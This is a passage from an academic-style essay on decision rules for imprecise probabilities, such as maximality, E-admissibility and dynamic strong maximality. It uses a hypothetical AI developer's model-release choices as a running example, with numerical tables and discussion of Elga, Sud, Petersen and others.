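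The same can happen in the dangerous direction. If the evidence on release A allowed any p from 0.39 to 0.9, its expected value would range from +0.25 to −12.5, and releasing would be permissible. If the lower limit were 0.41 instead, the highest expected value would be −0.25, and releasing would be forbidden. Because the ends of the set are judgement calls, a company that wants to release can stretch the set slightly to include a favourable probability, and one that wants to hold can do the reverse.

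Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that maximality can permit giving to a charity that looks far worse than another. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation saves the life of a child under five for about $4,500 by distributing bed nets. But saving lives also affects population size, the environment and the pace of invention, and nobody knows whether these distant effects are good or bad on balance. Even a tiny change in the chance of human extinction could outweigh everything else. Mogensen argues that some reasonable assignment of probabilities therefore favours Make-A-Wish, in which case maximality permits giving to it.

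He admits that he cannot prove the set must be that wide, and he is inclined to believe that the nets are the better choice. He claims that maximality is too plausible to rule out, since every rival he considers has serious faults of its own. Someone more confident about the nets than about any decision rule could instead reject maximality.

E-admissibility might be less permissive here. Suppose the nets look bad under some probability because they increase the population, which does great harm. Family planning would then look even better than granting wishes. If, under every probability where the nets look bad, some such alternative looks better than Make-A-Wish, then Make-A-Wish is never best and E-admissibility forbids donating to it. But Mogensen doubts that suitable alternatives exist, because programmes that seem sensible often have no effect or do harm.

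A proposed pause in AI development raises the same difficulty. Suppose the evidence puts the probability that a pause would reduce extinction risk between 0.45 and 0.65. If supporting a pause is worth +1 when it reduces the risk and −1 when it does not, and opposing it is worth the reverse, then support has an expected value between −0.1 and +0.3, and opposition has one between −0.3 and +0.1. Maximality permits supporting the pause, opposing it and doing nothing. It would permit the same three options if the range were 0 to 1, so narrowing the range to 0.45–0.65 does not change which options are permitted.

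One reply is that this complaint treats the middle of the range as more likely than its ends. In a discussion of *Defusing cluelessness*, a commenter argues that each probability in the set is one way of completing the evidence, and that nothing in the set marks any of them as an outlier. If a probability is less plausible than the others, it should not be in the set. Saying that "most" of the probabilities favour an option requires a way to weigh them against each other, which the evidence does not provide.

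This is a good reply if the set contains only probabilities that the evidence cannot separate. It is weaker for the sets people draw up in practice. A developer who writes down "0.2 to 0.8" has probably included the ends to be safe and would take 0.5 more seriously than 0.2. Similarly, according to the essay, people who can tell plausible probabilities from implausible ones can probably also make finer distinctions. But dropping the least plausible probabilities would only move the edge of the set, and the verdict could still change at the new edge.

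The essay therefore proposes that one option can be better than another to a degree. A simple version compares the midpoints of the options' ranges. Another commenter objected that such a rule can reverse its ranking of two options because of an event that happens whatever the person chooses. The author's own example has four probabilities, two options A and B, and a background event Z that occurs either way.

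| | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| A with Z | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B with Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The midpoint rule favours A without Z and B with Z, although Z adds the same amount to both options under each probability. The author replies that this can happen only when neither option is better under every probability, and that the background may legitimately matter when people compare total outcomes. This seems a serious drawback for release decisions. If Z were a rival company's release that nobody could prevent, it could reverse a developer's decision without changing the difference the developer's own model makes under any probability. Maximality avoids this problem because it depends only on those differences.

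Other rules, such as the worst-case rule, also always rank the options, even where maximality does not. But Mogensen points out that any rule that ranks more pairs by expected value than maximality does must sometimes prefer an option even though some probability function in the set does not give that option the higher expected value.

A defender of maximality can also accept that the rule leaves many options open and deny that this is a fault. De Bock notes that an option the rule does not reject need not count as chosen. Considerations other than expected value, such as a promise to customers or a legal duty, can therefore still narrow the choice. Walley and Levi both allow tie-breakers for this purpose. For release A, a developer that breaks the tie by comparing the lowest expected values will hold, and one that compares the highest will release. Levi regards such a tie-breaker as expressing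 the decision-maker's goals and values, not a judgement about how probable H is.

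## Can releases that are each permissible be worse together than releasing nothing?

In the two-release example, a developer can follow maximality at both decisions and still get a worse result than if it had released nothing. Release A, the flaw-finding model, has an expected value of 10 − 25p, where p is the probability of H, the hypothesis that attackers mainly lack undiscovered flaws. Release B, the flaw-testing model, gains 10 if H is true and loses 15 if it is false:

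E_p(B) = 10p − 15(1 − p) = 25p − 15

Release A gains 10 if the first of two hypotheses is true and loses 15 if the second is true, while release B does the reverse. If p is the probability of the second hypothesis, A is better than holding when p is below 0.4, and B is better than holding when p is above 0.6. The evidence allows any p from 0.2 to 0.8, so each release is permissible by itself. But making both releases loses 5 in total whichever hypothesis is true, which is worse than releasing nothing.

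| What the developer releases | Value if H | Value if not-H | Range of expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | −15 | +10 | −10 to +5 |
| B only | +10 | −15 | −10 to +5 |
| Both | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Maximality also permits the developer to release B at the second decision. With A already out, the choice is between A alone and both, and adding B still changes the expected value by 25p − 15. If p is 0.8, for example, A alone is worth −10 and both together are worth −5, so releasing B would recover part of the loss. The developer can defend releasing A on the grounds that p might be 0.2, and later defend releasing B on the grounds that p might be 0.8, but p cannot have both values. E-admissibility permits the same two releases, since each decision offers only two options.

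If the developer chose once from the four rows of the table, the two rules would forbid releasing both models, because releasing nothing is better under every probability. In the sequential version, the developer never has a single choice that includes both of these options. *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (Bradley, 2019) distinguishes one-shot and sequential versions of a similar problem in the same way.

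### Elga's two bets

The releases reverse an example from *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010). Someone is offered two bets on H, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. She knows from the start that she will be offered both, learns nothing about H in between, and cares only about money. Accepting both bets guarantees a $5 gain, while refusing both gains nothing.

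Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person will accept at least one of the bets, though she may refuse the other if she is confident enough about H. Anyone with a single probability for H meets this requirement, because bet A is worth taking below 60 percent and bet B is worth taking above 40 percent. But under maximality, someone whose set of probabilities for H runs from 10 to 80 percent may refuse bet A and then refuse bet B.

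The two releases have the payoffs of Elga's bets with the signs reversed. Release A has the payoffs of a bookmaker who offers bet B, and release B has those of a bookmaker who offers bet A. The person in Elga's example misses a certain gain by refusing both bets, whereas the developer takes a certain loss by making both releases. According to Bradley, the economist Peter Hammond raised a similar problem for E-admissibility in 1988.

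Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have single probabilities, never sets of them. He argues by elimination, looking for a rule that would let someone with a set of probabilities choose sensibly. Permissive rules such as maximality allow her to refuse both bets. A strict rule could require her to bet as if her probability were the midpoint of the range, 45 percent here. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then have to be worth exactly $45 to her. Elga argues that if her evidence is too thin to fix a probability that precisely, it is also too thin to fix a price.

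Another proposal is that acting narrows her set of probabilities. Refusing bet A would leave only those from 60 to 80 percent, and she would then accept bet B. Elga objects that her choice is not evidence about H. By the same rule, someone unsure about the weather would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho. Likewise, a developer would become confident that attackers already have plenty of flaws just because it had released the flaw-finding model.

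The remaining proposals require an agent to follow a plan, or to avoid sequences of choices that are bad as a whole. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has refused bet A and is now considering bet B. In another, she is considering bet B but was never offered bet A. Bet B has the same consequences for her in both situations, and her beliefs about H are the same, so Elga thinks she can't be required to accept it in one and free to refuse it in the other.

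In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that his argument does not defeat the worst-case rule, which picks the option with the highest minimum expected value. A bettor who follows this rule may refuse both bets only if she fails to look ahead. If she looks ahead, she sees that she would accept bet B after accepting bet A, for a certain $5, and would refuse B after refusing A, so she accepts both. By the same reasoning, the developer should hold both releases. If it released A, it would also release B, because that would raise the lowest expected value from −10 to −5. If it held A, it would also hold B. It is therefore choosing between −5 for releasing both and 0 for holding both. Elga adds that the worst-case rule has odd results elsewhere. He also accepts the philosopher Sarah Moss's correction to his claim that people who bet by the midpoint rule behave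 as if they had precise probabilities. Some of them do not, which makes the midpoint rule even worse than he had thought.

A developer that used a single probability would never make both releases. But if it picked that probability arbitrarily from the range, the arbitrary choice would determine which model it released, if any. The developer can avoid the loss from making both releases by meeting a weaker requirement than using one probability for every purpose.

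### One probability behind every step

The two releases go wrong because no single probability in the set supports both of them. Let f₁, f₂, …, fₙ be the values that the steps of a path add compared with holding. A common supporting probability is a probability q in the set M under which every step is at least as good as holding, so that E_q(fᵢ) ≥ 0 for each i. If the values of the steps add up, so do their expected values:

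E_q(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) = E_q(f₁) + E_q(f₂) + … + E_q(fₙ) ≥ 0

Under q, the path is therefore at least as good as releasing nothing, so releasing nothing cannot be better under every probability in the set. The path may still be worse under most of them, and another path may be better than both.

In the example, release A is justified only if p is at most 0.4 and release B only if p is at least 0.6, so no single value of p supports both. Refusing both of Elga's bets fails for the same reason, since refusing bet A is justified only if the probability is at least 0.6 and refusing bet B only if it is at most 0.4. Now suppose each release gained 15 in its good case and lost 10 in its bad case. Any p from 0.4 to 0.6 would then support both releases, and together they would gain 5 for certain.

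The proof also covers releases that interact, provided the developer values each release in light of what is already out. If attackers could combine the two models to do a further 4 units of damage, that damage would count against whichever model came second, so the values of the steps would still add up to the value of the path.

Checking each release only against the one before it does not rule out a combined loss. Suppose exactly one of three hypotheses is true, and the evidence allows any probabilities of at least 0.1 each. Each of three models loses 7 if its own hypothesis is true and gains 3 otherwise, so if that hypothesis has probability pᵢ, releasing the model has an expected value of 3 − 10pᵢ. A probability assignment supports a release if this value is not negative, which requires pᵢ to be at most 0.3. Any two releases are supported by some shared assignment, such as one that gives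 their hypotheses 0.3 each and the third 0.4. No assignment supports all three, because three probabilities of at most 0.3 cannot add up to 1. Releasing all three yields −7 + 3 + 3 = −1 whichever hypothesis is true, which is worse than the 0 from releasing nothing.

Lacking a common supporting probability does not always make a path worse than releasing nothing. There is, however, a partial converse if the list of states is finite and the set of probabilities is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its own endpoints and every mixture of its members. The range from 0.2 to 0.8 meets both conditions. If no probability in such a set supports every step, there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, none negative and not all zero, such that

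w₁E_p(f₁) + w₂E_p(f₂) + … + wₙE_p(fₙ) < 0 for every p in M.

To see why, we can plot each probability as a point whose coordinates are the expected values of the steps. These points form a closed, bounded and convex set. There is no common supporting probability, so every point has at least one negative coordinate. By a standard theorem, a flat boundary (a straight line if there are two steps) separates these points from the region where no coordinate is negative. The weights describe the tilt of that boundary. No weight can be negative, because the region extends without limit in the positive direction of each coordinate.

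The combination that is certain to lose may weight the releases unequally, so the releases a developer actually makes may avoid a certain loss. Suppose B is replaced by a larger release that gains 30 if H is true and loses 45 if it is false. This release still needs a p of at least 0.6, so no single probability supports both it and A. But the two together are worth 50p − 35, which is +5 if p is 0.8, so releasing nothing is no longer better under every probability. The losing combination gives A three times the weight of the larger release, and three releases like A plus one large one are worth −15 whether H is true or false. A developer that keeps making releases of these two kinds could therefore reach a certain loss later, even though its first two releases don't produce one.

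### A chain of swaps

A developer can also end up with a worse option than the one it started with, even if it releases at most one model. In the earlier example, publishing a model's weights was worth between −6 and +4, holding was worth 0, and monitored access was worth 1 more than publishing under every probability.

Suppose the developer already offers monitored access and considers withdrawing it. Access might be worth −5, so maximality permits the swap to holding. The developer then disbands its monitoring team. When the committee reconsiders the model a few months later, its only options are to keep holding or to publish the weights. Publishing might be worth +4, so maximality permits that swap too. The developer has replaced monitored access with publication, which is 1 point worse whatever the true probabilities are. If monitored access had still been available, maximality would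 have forbidden publishing.

The proof about common support also applies here if staying put replaces holding. The swap from access to holding requires a probability under which publishing is worth −1 or less, while the swap from holding to publishing requires one under which publishing is worth 0 or more, and no probability meets both conditions. The final result is worse than the developer's starting point, but not necessarily worse than releasing nothing, since published weights might still be worth +4.

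Publishing weights ends the chain because nobody can undo it, but with hosted access the developer could suspend and reopen access repeatedly. Suppose each reopening has weaker monitoring that makes access worth 1 point less, and the stronger monitoring is no longer available. After five rounds, access would be worth between −10 and 0. Maximality would forbid a sixth reopening, because access would then be worth at most −1. The rule limits the total loss, but the limit depends on the most favourable probability in the set. If access had started with a highest expected value of +20, the developer could have lost 20 points this way.

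### Is it irrational to make both releases?

Elga supports his main premise only by asking readers to imagine someone refusing both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that the premise does not follow from the principle that nobody should choose an option when another is better in every case. The person decides on bet A while bet B is still undecided, and when she decides on bet B, her choice about bet A is already made. She therefore never chooses "neither" over "both". The developer could make the same argument about its two releases.

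Levi accepts that refusing both bets can be permissible. According to Elga, Levi denies that people must rely on the same probability in two separate decisions, and thinks that requiring this would make their judgements too rigid over time. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them. Bradley later summarised their view: a decision rule may permit someone to take a sure loss but must never oblige them to.

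Maximality passes that test in the two-release example, because the developer may hold at either decision. This is a reasonable defence of maximality as an account of what a rational person may do, but it is weaker if a company uses the rule to control its releases. Revenue and competition push the company to release whenever the rule allows it, so the releases the rule permits are likely to happen.

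What the developer knew in advance also matters. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, sees nothing irrational in refusing both bets if the person did not know that the second was coming. The person did worse than she could have, but she lacked the information to avoid it. A developer might say this about a model that nobody had planned when it released the previous one, but hardly about a successor that was already in training.

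Sud also describes a variant in which one twin decides on the first bet and the other decides on the second, but all the money goes to the first twin. He argues that refusing both bets no longer intuitively seems wrong, because no single person made both choices. If one company makes release A and a rival makes release B, the public still loses 5, even though neither company has made a bad sequence of decisions.

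### Looking ahead

Many of Elga's critics argue that people can avoid the loss by anticipating their own later choices. Chandler weakens Elga's principle so that it applies only to a person who knows her own beliefs, knows that they will stay the same, remembers her first choice, and is certain that she will choose rationally at the second bet. He proves that under these conditions the worst-case rule always leads her to accept at least one bet. But E-admissibility and maximality still allow her to refuse both. They permit either choice at the second bet whatever she did at the first, so she cannot predict her second choice from knowing that she will follow the rule.

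Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, argues that this difficulty affects the other rules too. She imagines offering someone with only a vague opinion about the weather a bet that costs 45 cents now and pays a dollar if it rains on a distant date. The person might accept or refuse on a whim, and might decide differently if the offer came again five minutes later. Mahtani thinks such instability is typical of people with imprecise probabilities. If they cannot predict their own later choices, they cannot take them into account when deciding on the first bet. A release committee whose members change between meetings would probably find its later choices even harder to predict.

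Mahtani does not side with Elga, however. She argues that if rational people always bet as a single stable probability would dictate, then nearly everyone is irrational in the everyday sense of the word. She regards the planning and sequence proposals as the remaining serious candidates, if someone can answer Elga's objections.

Sud's own rule takes later choices into account without predicting which one the person will make. She must avoid a first step that some later permissible choice could turn into a bad path, if another first step carries no such danger. In Elga's example she must accept bet A, because if she refuses it she might refuse bet B as well. In the release example the developer must hold the first model, A, because releasing it could lead to releasing both. Holding A leads to releasing only B or nothing, and each of those is best under some probability. If the flaw-testing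 model were ready first, the developer would have to hold that one instead, so which model it may release would depend on the order in which its engineers finish them.

Sud proves that his rule always works for a finite series of choices between two bets on the same unknown proposition, if the person knows in advance which choices are coming. The proof finds a single probability that supports every step the rule allows. It is the probability at which the last choice still open is exactly balanced, where a choice is open if some probabilities in the set favour one option and some favour the other. For the two releases, this probability is 0.6. At 0.6, release A is worth −5, so the developer holds, and release B is worth 0, so either choice is fine.

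He then repairs Elga's argument with a puzzle that his rule does not resolve. A contestant on a game show picks one of three doors, then one of three more, and collects the money behind both. The prizes depend on whether a proposition is true, and its probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Door 4 pays $4 if the proposition is true and costs $4 if it is false, door 5 does the reverse, and door 6 pays $2 either way. Each of these doors is best under some probability, so the contestant may pick any of them at the second stage.

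| First door (prize if true / if false) | Second door that spoils it | Total if true / if false | A pair that is better either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 ($9 / $5) | Door 5 | $5 / $9 | Doors 2 and 6 ($7 / $12) |
| Door 2 ($5 / $10) | Door 4 | $9 / $6 | Doors 1 and 6 ($11 / $7) |
| Door 3 ($8 / $7) | Door 5 | $4 / $11 | Doors 2 and 6 ($7 / $12) |

No choice of first door is safe, so looking ahead does not help. Release decisions are more like this game than like Elga's bets, because a developer can usually choose among several forms of access for each model.

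Another case, which Sud credits to Seamus Bradley, involves only two options at a time. Suppose a developer cannot rank two models and can pay for extra safeguards on only one of them before choosing which to release. The safeguards add 1 point to that model under every probability, which is not enough to settle the ranking. The developer may therefore pay to protect one model and then release the other. It would have done 1 point better by protecting the model it released, and this could happen whichever model it protected.

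### Should every path have a common supporting probability?

A developer could avoid all these losses by requiring that one probability in the set support every step. Other replies to Elga contain similar ideas. Moss suggests people identify with one probability in their set at a time and rarely change it between decisions made close together. Susanna Rinard, as Bradley describes her view, holds that refusing both bets is definitely impermissible because no probability in the set supports the combination. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, also thinks Elga's argument fails if imprecise probabilities are a form of vagueness.

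Switching probabilities freely between releases would bring the loss back. *How to be imprecise and yet immune to sure loss* discusses philosopher Richard Bradley's proposal that people adopt a precise probability as a proxy when they have to decide, then abandon it afterwards. If a developer did this with 0.3 for release A and 0.7 for release B, each release would have an expected value of +2.5, but the pair would still be worth −5.

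Seamus Bradley objects that requiring a single supporting probability rules out the choices that make sets of probabilities attractive. He returns to Ellsberg's urn of 30 red marbles and 60 blue or yellow ones, but has the person bet on two draws, with the first marble put back before the second. Someone who prefers known odds bets on red over blue in the first draw, and on "blue or yellow" over "red or yellow" in the second. As in the original case, no single probability can justify both preferences, so Moss's, Rinard's and Sud's rules cannot justify them, and neither can Elga's own view.

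However, these preferences also have a drawback. Suppose the urn holds at least one blue marble and the bet on blue pays slightly more than the other bets. Someone who strongly dislikes unknown odds would still choose red and then "blue or yellow". If each winning bet pays 1, those two bets have a combined expected value of 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. If the probability of drawing blue is b, betting on blue and then on "red or yellow" is worth b + (1 − b) = 1, plus the small bonus times b, which is higher under every probability in the set. So even here, making two choices that no single probability supports means passing up a better pair of bets. Some people may think the known odds are worth this small loss, but a developer has less reason to accept a certain loss of 5 across two releases.

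### Passing the test and exceeding the cap

A series of releases can have a common supporting probability and still exceed a risk cap. Suppose a developer makes twenty releases. Each gains 1 if all goes well and loses 100 if it leads to a severe harm, and the harms are independent. The probability of harm is the same for each release, and the evidence places it between 0.1 and 3 percent. If it is 0.9 percent, every release has a small positive expected value, so the series has a common supporting probability. But the chance of at least one severe harm is 16.5 percent, more than three times a total cap of 5 percent. If the probability is 3 percent, that chance rises to 45.6 percent.

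## Does choosing a whole plan in advance solve the problem?

The developer in the two-release example could decide about both models before releasing either, choosing among four plans. As before, p is the probability of H, the hypothesis that attackers mainly lack undiscovered flaws.

| Plan | Expected value | Best if p is | Under maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release nothing | 0 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Permissible |
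| Release A only | 10 − 25p | 0.2 to 0.4 | Permissible |
| Release B only | 25p − 15 | 0.6 to 0.8 | Permissible |
| Release both | −5 | Never | Forbidden |

E-admissibility gives the same answers as maximality, since every plan except releasing both is best for some p.

But the two rules can disagree about plans. Suppose the larger release from the earlier example replaces B, making the pair worth 50p − 35. No single plan beats the pair for every p, so maximality permits it. But dropping A improves on the pair if p is above 0.4, and dropping the larger release does so if p is below 0.6, so the pair is never the best plan and E-admissibility forbids it. A developer that wants one probability to support all its releases can get this by applying E-admissibility to whole plans.

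### After the first release

Suppose the developer plans to release only A, and then releases A. When B is ready, releasing it still changes the expected value by 25p − 15, so maximality permits a developer that considers only future consequences to release B.

Maximality ruled out the plan to release both only because the developer could still release nothing. Releasing A removed that option and so lifted the prohibition. Publishing the weights became permissible in the same way when staff left monitored access off the committee's list, but in a sequence the developer's own decisions remove the options.

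A developer that decides step by step, comparing each release with holding, never considers the two releases together. Reviewing all the remaining plans before each decision, which decision theorists call naive choice, doesn't help either. At the start, the developer rejects the plan to release both and begins the plan to release A only. At the second decision, the remaining plans are "A only" and "both", and it may choose either.

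### Predicting the later choice

The developer could instead predict what it will do about B and take that into account when deciding about A. This is called sophisticated choice. Chandler showed that someone who follows maximality can't make this prediction from the rule alone. The developer might know its own habits well enough to predict anyway, but a correct prediction helps in only one of four cases.

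| What the developer predicts about B | What it is choosing between when it decides about A | Does maximality permit A? |
|---|---|---|
| It will release B whatever happens | Both, or B only | Yes |
| It will hold B whatever happens | A only, or nothing | Yes |
| It will release B only if A is out | Both, or nothing | No |
| It will release B only if A is not out | A only, or B only | Yes |

Suppose the sales team has promised B to customers, so the developer knows that it will release B whatever happens. Releasing A is then worth 10 − 25p more than holding it, as if B did not exist. Maximality permits A, and the developer can end up releasing both models even though it predicted its later choice correctly. It can't compare this result with releasing nothing, because it can't rely on itself to hold B.

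*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) describes a procedure that the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed for cases where the later choice is open. The developer works through each possible later choice separately and then compares the results. One result here would be releasing nothing, so the comparison would exclude releasing both. But this works only if the developer then follows the chosen plan unless it has a positive reason to deviate, which step-by-step maximality does not require.

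### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen introduced resolute choice in 1990. A resolute developer picks a plan at the start and carries it out. If the plan is to release A only, the developer withholds B when the time comes.

The usual worry about resolute choice is that a plan may require an act that the person would rather not do when the time comes. Petersen includes this in his description of the principle, although a reader of his post replied that McClennen never spoke of acting against one's preferences and that the idea is David Gauthier's. The worry doesn't arise in the two-release example, because maximality already permits the developer to hold B.

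A theorem by Huntley and Troffaes (2012), in *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions*, implies that this is true well beyond the example. They compared two ways of finding the permissible plans. One is to list every plan and apply the decision rule to the whole list. If each path has n decisions, there are at least 2^n plans, or more than a million for twenty releases. The other is backward induction. The decision-maker starts with the last decisions, discards the options that the rule forbids there, and keeps the rest as partial plans. She then moves back one step, combines the remaining partial plans, applies the rule again, and continues to the start.

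Their example is a walker deciding whether to take a waterproof and whether to buy a newspaper first for its weather forecast. With the waterproof, the walk is worth 10 in rain and 15 in dry weather, compared with 5 and 20 without it. The forecast is informative, but the walker gives a weight of one tenth to the possibility that her probabilities are wrong in some unknown way. Under every probability, taking the waterproof is better after a forecast of rain and leaving it is better after a dry forecast. This reduces the six possible plans to three: buy the paper and follow it, take the waterproof without buying the paper, or leave both. She should buy the paper if it costs less than 0.58 and should not if it costs more than 1.58. Between those prices, all three plans are permissible. With precise probabilities, she would buy the paper if it cost less than 1.2.

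Comparing all six plans at once gives the same answers. Huntley and Troffaes prove that the two methods always agree for maximality and E-admissibility, as long as no probability in the set is zero. The methods can disagree for the worst-case rule or for interval dominance, which compares only the options' ranges.

The reason is that interval dominance violates the condition that if a rule forbids an option after some event, a plan that includes this option should not become permissible while the event is still uncertain. Suppose option X is worth exactly 1 and option Y is worth between 2 and 3. Interval dominance excludes X. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the person gets to choose between X and Y. If she doesn't, she receives something worth between 1 and 3, depending on the same unknown probability as Y. The plan to choose X is then worth between 1 and 2, and the plan to choose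 Y between 1.5 and 3. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance now permits the plan to choose X. Maximality still forbids it, because the plan to choose Y is better whatever the unknown probability is. Interval dominance is still useful for discarding some plans with little computation before applying maximality to the rest, since it never discards a plan that maximality would permit.

The theorem implies that, under maximality, every part of a permissible plan is itself permissible when the decision-maker reaches it. A developer that adopts a permissible plan and keeps to it will therefore never have to take a step that maximality forbids at the time, as long as its probabilities change only in response to new evidence.

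The reverse is not true, so the theorem doesn't solve the problem of the two releases. Backward induction keeps both options at the last step, since releasing B is permissible after A. It discards the plan to release both only when it reaches the start and compares that plan with releasing nothing. The result is a list of plans, and the developer can still depart from its plan later. Huntley and Troffaes point out that an option can be permissible at a later decision without belonging to any permissible plan for the whole problem, and that a person keeps to a plan only through her own resolve. They add that she might accept this kind of solution only if she cannot change her mind, for example because she has instructed other people to carry out the plan.

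### Counting the options already turned down

A developer can also avoid the loss by never settling for an option that is worse than one it previously turned down, a policy proposed in *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023). By releasing A, the developer turned down releasing nothing. Under every probability, releasing B as well would leave it worse off than releasing nothing, so the policy forbids B. The policy also prevents the chain of swaps from monitored access to published weights, since publication is worse than the access the developer gave up.

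Petersen's rule, dynamic strong maximality, is a formal version of this idea. He developed it in a debate about AI agents that would let people shut them down. Thornley had proposed giving such agents incomplete preferences, and critics replied that these agents would make choices that left them worse off by their own standards. Petersen set out to show that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid such choices.

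His starting point is strong maximality, a rule from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). It removes every option that another option beats, and then every option that is exactly as good as one it has removed. When preferences come from expected values under a set of probabilities, the extra removal makes no difference. If two options have the same expected value under every probability, whatever beats one also beats the other. For release decisions, Petersen's rule therefore amounts to maximality with a condition about the past. A plan is permissible at a given point if

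(a) no plan that is still open beats it, and

(b) no plan beat it at an earlier point.

Condition (b) has to take into account plans that are no longer available, or it would not exclude anything in the two-release example. At the start, the developer may choose any plan except releasing both. If it releases A, both remaining plans satisfy condition (a), but releasing both fails condition (b) because releasing nothing beat it at the start, so the developer must hold B. If it holds A, it may release B or hold B too.

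Petersen's rule is more permissive than Sud's, which required the developer to hold whichever model was ready first. Under Petersen's rule, the developer may release either model but must then hold the other. The rule also works for Sud's game show, in which each first door could lead to a bad total. The contestant may pick any first door, and the rule then excludes the second door that would lead to a bad total. If she picks door 1, for example, she may not then pick door 5, because the total of $5 or $9 is worse than the $7 or $12 she could have won with doors 2 and 6.

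Petersen proves that the plans an agent permits at the start stay permissible as it carries them out, and that whatever it permits later was already part of a permissible plan. His proofs assume that the agent's probabilities are precise and that the incompleteness comes from its values. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, apply the rule to sets of probabilities. They argue that someone with imprecise beliefs can choose any plan the rule permits and still be immune to sure losses. They allow other principles, such as the worst-case rule or a moral constraint, to settle which plan to choose.

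In the discussion of *Winning isn't enough*, a reader asked whether someone who recalculates the permissible plans at every step would be safe. The answer was no, unless she also excludes the plans that were worse from her earlier point of view. A release committee that ignores its earlier comparisons at each meeting gets no protection from the rule, however carefully it compares the plans that remain.

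Planning can also exclude options that step-by-step choice would permit. Suppose the developer can test release A before deciding how widely to offer it. The test clears the model 60 percent of the time if attackers already have plenty of flaws, and 40 percent of the time if they lack them. A clear result moves the range for p from 0.2–0.8 to about 0.14–0.73, and a bad result moves it to about 0.27–0.86. Both ranges include 0.4, where releasing and holding are equally good, so neither result settles whether to release.

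| Plan | Value if H | Value if not-H |
|---|---|---|
| Offer the model to half the customers whatever the test finds | −7.5 | +5 |
| Offer it to all customers if the test clears it, otherwise hold | −6 | +6 |

If offering the model to half the customers has half the effect, the plan that depends on the test is better whether H is true or false. Maximality therefore forbids a policy of offering the model to half the customers whatever the test shows, though it would permit that offer after each result considered on its own. A commenter on *Winning isn't enough* used a similar example to suggest that responding to evidence can be clearly better even when none of the possible responses is. The reply was that gathering evidence has side effects of its own. In this example, the plan with the test would still be better under every probability than offering the model untested to half the customers,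 if running the test lowered the plan's value by less than 1.1 points.

### Should the past matter?

The main objection is that the developer can change only the future. Once A is out, releasing B has the same consequences whether or not the developer could once have released nothing. Elga makes this point about bets with the case of Sally, who considers the same bet with and without an earlier offer.

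In the case of releases, two developers might each have a copy of B ready. One has released A. The other never had A, but a rival has released a model just like it. The public faces the same dangers in both cases, and B would change them in the same way. Yet dynamic strong maximality forbids only the first developer from releasing B. This may even prevent that developer from limiting the damage, since B would recover part of the loss if p is 0.8.

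Brian Hedden's theory of time-slice rationality gives the objection a general basis. As Clifton and DiGiovanni explain it, a person at one time and the same person later are different decision-makers. The later one has no duty to avoid what only the earlier one would have seen as a loss, but the earlier one should bind the later one if she can. The theory fits a company better than a person, because the members of a company's release committee may be different people two years later.

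Defenders of the rule can point out that it never requires the first developer to choose an option that is worse given its evidence. The developer can't rank releasing B against holding it on that evidence, so it needs another reason to choose, and an earlier plan is at least as good a reason as a sales target. The objection would be much stronger if releasing B were better than holding it under every probability, but then condition (a) would forbid holding it.

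The developer can also justify holding B by the policy it adopted before either release. It could see then that some ways of treating the two models led to a certain loss of 5. A policy of counting past releases, unlike one of ignoring them, rules out that loss. Holding B may still turn out worse once A is out, and will if p is 0.8. The policy guarantees only that the developer won't end up with a series of releases that it could have known from the start was worse than releasing nothing.

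This seems a good enough reason for a company to have such a policy, though it doesn't prove that ignoring the past is irrational. The policy also covers only the company's own choices, not its rivals'.

A critic in the discussion of Petersen's rule raised a different concern, that an agent following it would behave as if it had complete preferences once it had picked a plan. After releasing A and holding B, the developer looks like one that believed p was 0.3 all along. But if its engineers unexpectedly improve B so that it gains 16 if H is true and loses only 9 if H is false, A and B together would yield +1 either way. A developer following Petersen's rule may then release B, whereas one that really believed p was 0.3 would still refuse, because B by itself would have an expected value of −1.5.

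### The self-torturer

In the two-release example, the developer can calculate in advance that the whole series is a mistake, and no step is better than holding under every probability. Planning is harder when each step looks like a definite improvement. In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who agrees to wear a device that sends an electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never go back. The difference between neighbouring settings is too small to feel, so each week he prefers to take the money. At the top settings he is in agony and would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

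He is certain about the facts. His preferences are circular, since he prefers each setting to the one below it but prefers 0 to 1,000. Quinn answered that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. This is harder than holding B, because when the man reaches the stopping point he would prefer to take one more step.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argued in 2012 that the man has a vague project, to live without serious pain. No single step makes the difference between the project's success and failure, so he may take any given step but not all of them. If he goes to 1,000, he has acted irrationally over the whole period even though no single choice was irrational. On this view, he doesn't need a precise plan to be rational, as long as he stops somewhere acceptable.

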